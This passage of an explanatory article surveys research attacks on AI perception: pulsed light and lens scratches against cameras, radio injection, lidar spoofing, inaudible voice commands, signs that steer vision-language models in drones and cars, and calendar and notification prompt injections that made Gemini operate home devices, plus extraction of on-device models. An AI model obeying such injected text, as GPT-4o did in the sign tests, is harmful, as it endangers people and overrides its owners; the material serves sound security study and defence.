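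Domeke and colleagues developed a newer attack, FLASH, that depends less on the camera's exact timing. Many cameras take several pictures with different exposure times and merge them to keep both the bright and dark parts of a scene visible. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays the same across the exposures. A pulsed lamp adds a lot of light to some exposures and little to others, so the merged picture can come out much too dark or too bright.

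The researchers pointed a 2-watt flashlight at seven cameras from 2 metres away in dim light. One was Wyze's Battery Cam Pro.

| Light aimed at the Wyze camera | Median brightness of the picture |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2 |
| Steady | 68.2 |
| Flashing at random rates | 81.5 |
| FLASH pulses | 9.0 |

Compared with steady light, the pulses darkened about a third of the frames by at least 80%. In all ten trials with pulses, the camera also turned on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would in darkness. It never did this under the other two kinds of light. But the picture was almost as dark before anyone switched on the flashlight, so most of the measured difference comes from the steady light brightening the scene. The Wyze tests measured brightness but did not check whether the camera still detected people.

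Other cameras reacted differently. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro darkened extremely, while pictures from the Raspberry Pi AI Camera only became brighter. More than a quarter of the frames from a camera that did not merge exposures also darkened by at least half, so merging cannot be the only cause. In simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below 8% in daylight.

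Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and the display showed neither a clear path nor a blocked one. An attacker would struggle to keep a lamp in that position in front of a moving car.

A camera can defend against an attack by discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before merging them. In a night-time test, this method found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting a clean one, and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The test used the researchers' own merging software, though, and a manufacturer would have to build the check into the camera's image processor.

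### A scratch that headlights activate

An attacker using pulsed light must keep a lamp pointed at the camera, but a scratch on the lens remains after the attacker has left. The scratch scatters light from a bright, compact source, such as a headlight, into a streak across the picture. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used such streaks to mislead models that estimate distance from a single picture.

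A single picture does not contain enough information to determine distance, so models that estimate it rely on learned cues, such as an object's outline, its highlights and where it meets the ground. A streak near a car changes those cues. To find the best position and direction for two scratches, the researchers tried 100 combinations on a simulated lens and measured how far each one shifted the model's distance estimate. This search needs the model's outputs but not its weights.

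The researchers first added the simulated streaks to photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. At night, one model's distance estimates for the target cars fell by 32% on average, and another model's rose by 36%. Random scratches shifted the same two models' estimates by only 3% and 6%, so the arrangement of the scratches accounts for most of the effect. On scenes and cars that the search had not used, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. They had much less effect on models that detect objects and estimate their distance together, where the average shift never exceeded 8.5%.

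The researchers then engraved the scratches on acrylic and glass covers and mounted a clean camera next to the scratched one. As a white SUV drove towards them, the attack worked best when the car was 15 to 30 metres away. At its strongest, it made a car about 20 metres away appear to be about 26 metres away. With the car's lights off at night, the two cameras' average distance estimates differed by less than 2%, which confirms that the scratch does little without a bright light. The experiments did not test whether a car relying on these estimates would brake too late.

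A scratch on the camera's cover looks like ordinary wear, whereas the printed patterns that earlier attackers stuck on the lens marked every picture and looked suspicious to anyone who inspected the camera. The attacker still needs to be alone with the camera once, and each scratched cover affects only one vehicle.

### Radio interference in image chips

Wires inside a device can act as antennas. A strong radio signal creates small voltages in the cable between the image chip and the processor, and these add to the voltages that carry the picture. Some pixels then get wrong values, and whole rows can go missing. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the processor works out full colours from the order of the filters. When a row disappears, the processor assigns the wrong colours to the pixels that follow, and coloured strips appear in the picture.

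Such damage can hide objects or create false ones. One earlier attack succeeded in 81% to 99.3% of its object-detection tests, according to *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024). In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported that rainbow-like colours, a new form of the damage, also made detectors fail.

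Range seriously limits these attacks. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna against a camera connected to a Raspberry Pi. At their usual power of 3 watts, they saw coloured strips when the antenna was 5 centimetres from the camera but none at 20 centimetres. Producing the same effect at twice the distance takes about four times the power, so matching the 5-centimetre result from 10 metres would take about 120 kilowatts with the same antenna. This estimate is rough because the rule is less accurate so close to an antenna. A directional antenna would need less power.

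Metal shielding weakens the signal, but a camera needs an opening for its lens and usually another for a cable. Zhang and colleagues point out that devices meeting the official standards for radio interference have still been vulnerable, because those standards deal with accidental interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes radio signals that also disrupt lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, despite strict interference testing.

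The researchers propose a detector that needs no extra hardware. Many image chips have a few columns of permanently covered pixels, which the camera uses as a reference for black. Light from the scene never reaches these pixels, so a sudden change in their values suggests interference. The method measures how much the values vary and raises an alarm when the variation exceeds a threshold.

At the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally common, both error rates were between 0.9% and 4.2% on four chips. The check takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. It also responded to signals so weak that the strips were barely visible. The researchers could not read the real covered pixels in most commercial chips, so they taped over ordinary pixels, which have the same structure.

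For the default chip, the error rate was 2.7%. At 30 frames per second, that would mean about 49 false alarms a minute, so a camera would have to wait for several suspicious frames before alerting anyone. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of going unnoticed for 30 frames in a row. Like the formula for road signs, their calculation assumes independence, so it probably overstates the attacker's difficulty. The method only reports the interference, so the camera still lacks a usable picture.

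Radio attacks also work on sensors that don't capture images. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks on smart speakers and implanted medical devices. An implant that monitors the heart reads very small voltages through its wires, and a radio signal can add false voltages to them. To detect such attacks on a simple sensor, such as a thermometer or an industrial scale, designers can add a dummy circuit that picks up only the interference and compare its output with the sensor's. This is much harder with an image chip, because tiny differences between two sets of millions of pixels would cause false alarms.

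### False and missing points in a lidar scan

A lidar sends out a laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates the distance as

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that an object is 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after only 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point at 15 metres instead. Thousands of such measurements make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

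The number of lidar points an attacker can falsify has grown quickly. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that an attacker could reliably create about 60 fake points on a Velodyne lidar. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a later attack altered 99% of the points within an 83-degree angle, about 7,000 in total.

Attackers can also hide real objects from a lidar. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that replaces the real echoes with fake ones that appear to come from closer than the lidar's minimum range, so the lidar discards them. The attacker must know when the lidar will fire its next pulse, so newer lidars, which vary their timing at random, prevent this attack. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine popular lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and found a removal attack that does not depend on timing. It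 floods the receiver with rapid pulses, and the real echoes get lost among them.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing on a private road. Their system found an approaching car's lidar with an infrared camera, turned to follow it and fired lasers at it from up to 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian standing near the road from a trained detector in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the same detector found the pedestrian every time at distances of 10 to 40 metres.

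The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car, but during the attack it drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, they added a false wall to the scan, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there.

In these tests, Autoware.ai detected obstacles with a hand-written rule that grouped points lying close together, so the attack on the inflatable car did not exploit any weakness of a trained model. Neither a hand-written rule nor a trained model can detect an obstacle if its real points are missing.

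### Giving each laser pulse a fingerprint

Some lidars send pulses in pairs and vary the gap between the two at random. The sensor accepts an echo only if its gap matches the one sent. Manufacturers introduced this to keep lidars from interfering with each other, and it also makes an attack harder.

An attacker who fires many pulses can still match the random gap by chance. If the pulses arrive every *P* nanoseconds and the lidar tolerates an error of *τ* nanoseconds, the chance that some pair matches is about 2*τ*/*P*, capped at 1. With a tolerance of 20 nanoseconds, pulses 200 nanoseconds apart match 20% of the time, and pulses 40 nanoseconds apart always match. Firing faster therefore improves the attacker's odds, but firing too fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses.

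Sato and colleagues got round this by firing only when the lidar was scanning the direction of the object they wanted to hide, which gave the laser time to cool. In the laboratory, firing continuously had removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with this protection. Firing intermittently removed 100% from one and 96% from the other.

On the road, the interrupted flood hid the pedestrian in every case at distances of 40 to 70 metres, but in only 50% of cases at 20 to 30 metres. The 50% figure is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases at that distance without an attack.

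Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose varying the strength of the two pulses as well. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light, so the ratio between their strengths should survive the trip. The lidar accepts a pair only if

|measured gap − expected gap| ≤ *τ* and |measured ratio − expected ratio| ≤ *ε*

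where *ε* is the permitted error in the ratio. An attacker now has to match two random numbers at once.

| Protection | What it achieves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random pulse timing | Stops attacks that have to predict the next pulse | A continuous flood of pulses |
| Random gap between paired pulses | Limits a continuous flood to removing about 20% of points from two lidars | An interrupted, faster flood, which removed 96% to 100% |
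| Random gap and strength ratio | Kept 73% of measurements correct under a continuous flood, against 0% without it | 27% of measurements were still lost |

The 73% comes from an indoor test with a pedestrian figure 40 metres away. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and checked the ratios afterwards on a computer, so they have yet to show that the chip can do this in real time. They did not test the interrupted flood, and they say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses back to it would require another defence. Losing 27% of the points may not matter much for detection, because Sato and colleagues found that an attacker apparently has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian completely.

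More complicated fingerprints use extra pulses, and the added laser light can harm people's eyes. A manufacturer can compensate by weakening each pulse, but this reduces the sensor's range.

If a flood gets through, the lidar should at least be able to detect it, because the points scatter in a distinctive random pattern. Recovering the scene is much harder because the altered points contain almost no trace of the original objects, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down during a flood, as a human driver would in fog. Whether a flood leads to a collision also depends on how much the car relies on other sensors, as the chains of events in *SoK* (2025) show.

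### Shaped signals against trained and hand-written software

In the 2019 lidar study, placing fake points without considering the detector had limited effect. The researchers therefore calculated how to arrange the few points they could control so that a trained detector would report an obstacle. The false wall on the test road, by contrast, contained hundreds of points, enough for any software that groups nearby points to detect a wall. A trained detector may let an attacker get the same result with far fewer points, for the same reason that small pixel changes can alter an image model's answer.

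Shaped signals can also fool hand-written code. Many robots and self-driving cars work out their position by comparing each lidar scan with earlier ones to calculate how far they have moved. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked this calculation with a false wall that moved towards or away from the lidar. The wall moved far enough between scans to mislead the calculation, but not so far that the software would reject it as an error. It often succeeded even in places with many buildings or other landmarks, where fixed false walls had failed. The disturbance was large, covering up to 80 degrees of the lidar's view.

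Nagata and colleagues' defence checks whether the lidar's data is physically plausible by comparing the speed and direction calculated from it with those from motion sensors and the wheels, which lasers cannot affect. If the two sets of measurements differ too much, the vehicle ignores the lidar's position and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. The check detected position errors caused by the attack with more than 90% accuracy.

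A vehicle cannot rely on motion sensors for long, because small measurement errors add up as it moves. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

### Sound that shakes motion sensors

Sound can also make motion sensors give false readings. An accelerometer, which a phone uses to count steps, measures how far a tiny weight on springs moves. Sound makes the weight vibrate, most strongly at the weight's natural frequency, much as a child on a swing goes highest when someone pushes in time with the swing.

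Such a vibration is usually much faster than any real movement, so a chip might be expected to filter it out. But the chip measures the weight's position only at certain moments. If it takes *r* measurements a second, a vibration of frequency *f* appears in the data as a slower one with frequency

|*f* − *kr*|

where *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Suppose a chip takes 1,000 measurements a second and a sound vibrates the weight 3,000 times a second. Every measurement catches the weight at the same point in its swing, so the data show a steady acceleration. At 3,001 vibrations a second, they show a slow rocking movement, once per second.

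A filter has to remove the vibration before the chip takes its measurements, because afterwards the false movement looks exactly like a real one. Foam around the chip can weaken the sound, but it takes up space and may trap heat. The chip can also take measurements at slightly irregular intervals, so that the vibration shows up as noise instead of a steady movement. This stops the attacker from choosing a particular false movement, though the noise can still make the sensor useless.

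Sound can make a motion sensor register movement that isn't happening, a problem that step counters and drones had long before they used trained models. In a camera with image stabilisation, this can also affect a trained detector. The camera's motion sensor measures shake, and a motor moves the lens to compensate. If sound creates a false reading, the motor blurs a picture that would have been sharp, and the blur can make the detector miss an object or mislabel it. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that directed ultrasound at cameras.

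### Commands that nobody hears

Microphones are supposed to respond to sound, but they can also pick up commands that people nearby cannot hear. Ultrasound is too high for human ears. An attacker can vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone in the pattern of a spoken command *m*(*t*), which produces the signal

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) · cos(2π*ft*)

where *f* is the frequency of the tone. A perfect microphone would pass this on unchanged, and a filter would remove it. Real microphones and amplifiers distort strong signals slightly, which adds a small amount of *s*² to the output. Squaring the signal gives

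*s*² = ½(1 + *m*)² + ½(1 + *m*)² · cos(4π*ft*)

The second part is still ultrasound, and the filter removes it. The first part equals ½ + *m* + ½*m*², which includes the command *m* at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone has turned an inaudible signal into speech, so a filter placed after the microphone cannot remove the command without also removing real voices.

Laser light can have a similar effect. When an attacker varies the brightness of a laser in the pattern of a voice, the microphone's thin membrane and the air around it warm and cool in the same pattern. The membrane moves slightly, as it would if someone were speaking. Light passes through windows, so the attacker can stand outside the building, but must aim at the small opening over the microphone. An opaque cover would block the beam, though it must still let sound through.

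A clap-activated lamp follows a hand-written rule, so an attacker can trigger it with any loud enough noise but can do nothing else with it. A voice assistant with a trained speech model recognises thousands of different sentences, so a false signal can carry a command to unlock a door or buy something. The attacker may not need clear speech, because an adversarial example can make the model detect a command in sound that people would take for noise.

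A defender can look for the ½*m*² term, which adds very low frequencies that follow the loudness of the command and are scarce in ordinary speech. An attacker can make this trace fainter by varying the ultrasound less, because halving *m* reduces *m*² to a quarter. But halving *m* also halves the strength of the command, so the attacker has to move closer or use a more powerful loudspeaker.

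## Written words that a camera's language model takes as orders

Ultrasonic commands work because a voice assistant acts on any words that reach its microphone. Newer devices can also pick up words through a camera or from a message. They use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together and produces text. An outsider who gets their own words into the model's input, for example by holding up a sign, may be able to change what the device does. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the model treats the outsider's text as an instruction.

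Google's language model, Gemini, has replaced Google Assistant on its cameras, doorbells, speakers and displays, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. Gemini describes recorded events, summarises each day and searches old video for whatever the owner asks about, as Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains. Since May 2026, it has also been able to start smart-home routines when a camera sees an event that the owner has described in ordinary words. 9to5Google's examples are a raccoon near the bin and a red BMW entering the driveway.

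Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the calculation inside a vision-language model as

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

Here *I* is the picture and *p* is the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Two parts of the model, *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ, turn the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers. The language model *f*ₗ combines these lists and produces the answer *y*. If the picture contains a sign, the language model therefore receives the sign's words as the same kind of numbers as the owner's words. Developers can put markers around the owner's words, but the model has only learned from examples to give marked text more weight, and nothing in the arithmetic forces it to do so.

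An ordinary detector like the Wyze camera's can't follow instructions printed on a poster, though it could mistake the person holding the poster for a car.

### A paper label on an apple

The first warning came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone attached a handwritten "iPod" note to it.

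*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) traced such mistakes to units in the network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that, unlike an adversarial patch, they require only pen and paper.

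CLIP's mistake with the apple is less serious than it looks, because CLIP had to choose one label from a fixed list and the picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod". A model that answers in sentences can mention both, but it can also follow instructions written in the picture, which CLIP could not do.

### Signs that steered drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested whether a sign could control a machine that uses a language model to make decisions. In one task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In another, the driving program DriveLM looked at pictures from six cameras and chose a command such as stopping or turning. In a third, the program CloudTrack searched from a drone for a police car.

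Simply holding up a sign often failed. When a sign told DriveLM to proceed, it still correctly stopped for pedestrians, but it went ahead after the researchers changed the sign's colours. They therefore automated the search for effective signs. A second language model suggested wordings, and an algorithm tested combinations of wording and colour on a set of photographs, sampling all combinations equally at first and then concentrating on the kinds that had worked best. The attack was black-box, meaning that it did not require access to the model's internals, but the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the prompt the machine used.

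The tests used GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on photographs that the search had not used.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on the crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
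| DriveLM gives the attacker's command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack picks the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes without any sign, so the attack on its driving decisions added only 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect comes from the sign. The sign's wording matters most. GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in only 6% of cases when the sign was badly worded but had optimised colours. It did so in 26% of cases with a well-worded sign in plain black and white, and in 73% when the colours were also optimised and the sign was tested on the photographs used in the search.

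The drone's score rose to 92% in a simulator that carried out the model's decisions, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot parked in its way. They photographed the scene in different positions and lighting and counted how often each model ordered the car forward. GPT-4o did so in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the parked robot and 93% with a sign beside it. InternVL's figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

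These were all research systems, and both models have newer successors, so the percentages may not apply to a drone or car on sale today. The experiments also combine two kinds of failure. To mislead CloudTrack, the researchers put the police department's name on a civilian car, which is false evidence that might fool a human observer too. The sign telling a robot to drive into an obstacle is closer to an order, and a human driver would ignore it.

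Written commands are hard to defend against in vehicles because a car has to obey a real stop sign but ignore a handwritten sign telling it to speed up. Its makers therefore can't train it to disregard all writing. The right response depends on who put up the text and whether they had the authority to do so, which an image often doesn't show.

### Attacks that need less preparation

The CHAI search requires many queries to the target model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the text in advance, without querying the target system or knowing what its user will ask. The attacker then looks for places where a camera is likely to see the text. In simulated homes and cities, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and task.

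Simulations leave out some of the difficulties of real scenes. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, notes that most research on these attacks has used digital images and that few studies have tested text in real surroundings. Wearable cameras are an obvious target because their owners constantly walk past posters and signs put up by strangers.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) tested 20 written attacks on robots that sort objects. Some looked like ordinary signs, and others redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority or contradicted the user's command. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the text, so the model had not overlooked it or mistaken it for part of the background.

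The models also resisted in different ways. Gemini's reasoning explicitly rejected the text, while GPT-4o tended not to pick it up at all. Resistance that depends on missing the text could disappear when a manufacturer installs a model that reads better. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o reads better.

### Calendar invitations that opened a window

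An attacker doesn't have to be near a device that also reads messages. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used Google Calendar invitations to make Gemini open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights in a home. They needed only the victim's email address and a calendar set to accept the invitation.

The attacker hid instructions in the title of the calendar event. Nothing happened until the owner asked Gemini about upcoming appointments. Gemini's central model then called a calendar agent, a component that can read and change the calendar, and the agent returned the titles. The instructions in the attacker's title were to wait until the owner said something like "thanks" and then operate the windows. When the owner thanked Gemini, the central model called the agent that controls home devices.

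The delay bypassed a protection Google had built. The calendar agent could not call the home agent directly, and each agent's working text was private. But the calendar agent had to pass its output, including the attacker's words, to the central model, which was allowed to call any agent.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, including one that started a video call and streamed the victim to the attacker. They used their own accounts and recorded the attacks on video, but give no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack may not start, because the assistant first has to retrieve the poisoned event.

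The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's own product.

### Notifications that got past the repair

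Researchers soon got past Google's new defences. On 17 August 2025, less than two months after that statement, the security company SafeBreach reported another attack to Google, according to The Hacker News (2026). The lead researcher, Or Yair, had also worked on the calendar study. The instructions arrived in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and SafeBreach (2026) says they could again control smart-home devices.

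The attack exploited a difference between what the user hears and what Gemini's security check evaluates, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack*. SafeBreach hid parts of the conversation in a foreign language or in links that the assistant did not read aloud. The user's innocent reply could therefore register as approval of the attacker's request.

The attack could also save a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory. In SafeBreach's demonstration, Gemini stored the wrong name for the victim. This memory is tied to the account, so the false fact carried over from the phone to every other device where the victim used Gemini. The researchers also scheduled a daily task that read the victim's recent messages.

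Google confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers on its servers had stopped the notification attack. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026 and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

### Why code can separate data from instructions

The calendar attack closely resembles the one in which a Wi-Fi name ran a command on Wyze cameras. In both, an outsider supplies text that should be data, and the software treats part of it as an instruction. Some of the calendar titles imitated the markers that end a list of events, much as shell injections use special characters. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows that the CWE catalogue classes prompt injection as a form of command injection.

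A programmer can fix the Wyze flaw completely by passing the network name separately from the command. Gemini, however, has to interpret an event's title to answer a question about it. Nobody has found a way to let a language model use a text's meaning while guaranteeing that the text won't influence what the model does next.

Filtering out suspicious words doesn't solve this, because an attacker can phrase the same request in more ways than a list can cover. Burbano and colleagues got DriveLM to turn left with signs written in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. A trained classifier can recognise many more phrasings than a list of banned words, but it can also make mistakes.

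Even a small error rate matters when an attacker can try many times. If a classifier stops 99% of malicious invitations and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different invitations has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Similar invitations would probably fail together, which lowers the real figure, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Passing a Wi-Fi name separately remains equally effective however many times the attacker tries.

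Samarakoon and Muthugala measured three defences on their sorting robots:

| Defence | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Warning the model in its prompt | 75–100%, depending on the model |
| Adding a second verification stage | 85–100% |
| Covering all text in the picture before the model receives it | 100% |

Covering text stopped all 20 known attacks because the model never received the attacker's words. But the robot also loses every useful label, and a car could no longer read road signs. The software also has to find text before it can cover it, and the test doesn't rule out that a different typeface or bad lighting could make it miss some.

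### Limits on what the model may trigger

The more promising defences use hand-written code to limit the harm if an outsider gains control of what the model produces. Nassi and colleagues recommend that an assistant should not call another agent or open an app after reading outside data unless the user confirms it. Ordinary code can detect that the assistant has opened the calendar and is now trying to open a window, and block the second action. This check doesn't depend on the text of the calendar invitation, so clever phrasing doesn't help the attacker.

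This partly restores the separation that command injection lacks. The language model still can't reliably distinguish data from instructions, but the code around it can stop either one from operating the window. This protection depends on how completely the code tracks where text came from. If the assistant saves an attacker's sentence in its long-term memory and the code later treats that memory as the owner's words, the block no longer applies.

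Such a rule also interferes with useful requests. An owner who asks Gemini to heat the house before tomorrow's first meeting wants it to read the calendar and then operate the boiler. The assistant would have to ask for confirmation, and people who have to confirm many harmless actions may stop reading the questions. The notification attack shows that a spoken "yes" is weak evidence of consent. A safer design would have hand-written code display the exact action, such as opening the bedroom window, next to a button the owner must press.

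Another proposal is to run each request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user whenever the actions differ. This would catch an invitation that makes the assistant open a window when the user asks about appointments. It would also interrupt the heating request, because the assistant can't choose the right time without the calendar.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that combining such measures would reduce the risk of an attacker opening the windows from critical to medium. They did not test the combination, and based the estimate on their own judgement that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful computers and several months. The quick success of the notification attack is a reason for caution about this estimate, although Google had deployed different defences from those they assessed.

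Limits triggered by outside data don't help against a hidden ultrasonic command, because it arrives through the microphone as if the owner had spoken it and the code has no record of an outsider's message. Requiring a button press before a window opens would still stop the command from opening one.

Gemini's new camera routines limit what an attacker can do because the owner chooses the action in advance. A person with a sign might start the routine at the wrong time or keep it from starting, but shouldn't be able to substitute a different action. How much harm this could do depends on the routine. Turning on a porch light for a stranger is harmless, but unlocking the door for someone the model wrongly describes as a family member is dangerous.

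Limiting the actions a model can take doesn't protect the descriptions it writes. If a sign made Gemini report a burglar as a courier, the attack would need only that false notification, so the code would have no forbidden action to block. Burbano and colleagues did not test home cameras, so their success rates don't show how often this would work. A camera maker could cover any text in the image before the model describes the scene, but the description might then leave out the company name on a real courier's van.

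## The model file on the device and the code that runs it

An attacker designing a patch or a misleading sign does much better with a copy of the target model to practise on. A camera that recognises people without the cloud must contain its own model, so anyone who buys the camera gets a copy. With enough skill, they can extract the model, study it and change it. They can also look for errors in the hand-written code that loads and runs it.

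### What a copied model is worth

Someone attacking a model in the cloud can only send it inputs and read its answers. The owner of a device can read its storage, watch its software run and search its memory while the model is working. A manufacturer can make this harder, but the weights have to be somewhere on the device because the inference runtime uses them.

A copied model can be valuable. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that Face++, a supplier of face recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, which suggests that some of those companies had not paid.

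An attacker with a copy of the model can carry out a white-box attack, and can do so on their own computer, where the manufacturer cannot see or limit the attempts. Some attacks need only a working copy. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, extracted the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. One of them sorts text messages in Indian English, and it labelled all 20 of their test messages correctly. When they inserted invisible characters between the letters, the labels on 13 messages changed.

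An attacker may not need the file, because many developers start with a public model and retrain it slightly for their own task. *SoK*, a survey of research on AI models in phone apps, describes an attack that identified the public models behind apps and used them to fool 38 of 53 apps.

### From a file on a phone to a blurred picture

SafetyCore is a Google service for Android, introduced in November 2024, that runs on the phone and checks pictures for nudity. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and show a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model among the files SafetyCore had downloaded to a Pixel 6. The file was unencrypted, and a standard marker identified its format as TensorFlow Lite, which is common on phones and small devices.

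The file was not ready for an attack. Its format supports inference but not the calculation of gradients, and its weights were 8-bit whole numbers. Developers often round weights in this way, called quantisation, to save memory and computing time. The file also contains the two numbers needed to approximately undo the rounding:

*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*)

Here *q* is the stored whole number, *s* is the size of one step and *z* is the whole number that stands for zero. If *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 3, a stored 53 becomes a weight of 1.00, and rounding to the nearest step changes the original weight by at most 0.01. The researchers used an existing conversion tool to rebuild the whole model in a form that allows gradients to be computed, and they noticed no significant difference between the rebuilt model's results and the original's.

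The researchers still had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model takes colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and returns four scores. They found that explicit pictures pushed some of the scores above 0.5 and harmless ones did not. From this they knew which error to increase. They then used projected gradient descent, the method of many small steps described earlier, to alter three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three.

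The same calculation can lower the scores of an explicit picture so that the app shows it without blurring. The researchers did not illustrate this, for ethical reasons. They conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely with any picture, because every Android device uses the same model. The evidence for this broad claim is thin, since they present only three pictures and no success rate. They also resized each picture to the model's exact input size and saved it without JPEG compression, which would have removed part of the alteration.

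This attacker could send the altered image file itself to the phone instead of holding a printed pattern up to a camera, so every small pixel change arrived intact.

A copied model does not necessarily reveal its training data. Guyomard and colleagues also tried to reconstruct typical training images from SafetyCore's model. They suspect they failed because the pictures in each category were too varied.

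### How often developers leave models unprotected

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured how random its bytes looked, using the formula

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with the value *i*. The result is 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Encrypted files come very close to 8, while the unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. With a cut-off of 7.99, the researchers found that 602 of the apps, or 41%, did not protect their models at all.

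The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before the runtime can use it, so they ran the apps on their own phones and copied the decrypted models from memory. Most of the models were still there just before the apps released that memory. One lending app had encrypted its models twice, and this method still recovered them.

This study is the source of the widely repeated figure that attackers could extract 66% of protected models. The researchers tried 82 apps, managed to start the recognition function in 29 and extracted a model from 18 of those, which is 62%, not 66%. They chose many of the apps because they used popular models, so the rate for all protected apps may be different. But companies often buy the same model from one supplier, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

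Later studies suggest that extraction has become harder but is still practical. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that an existing method for copying models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a trial. Because developers had written their own decryption routines, the researchers instead traced the calls an app makes while its model is running. *DEMISTIFY* automated much of this work and also found developers' protections insufficient.

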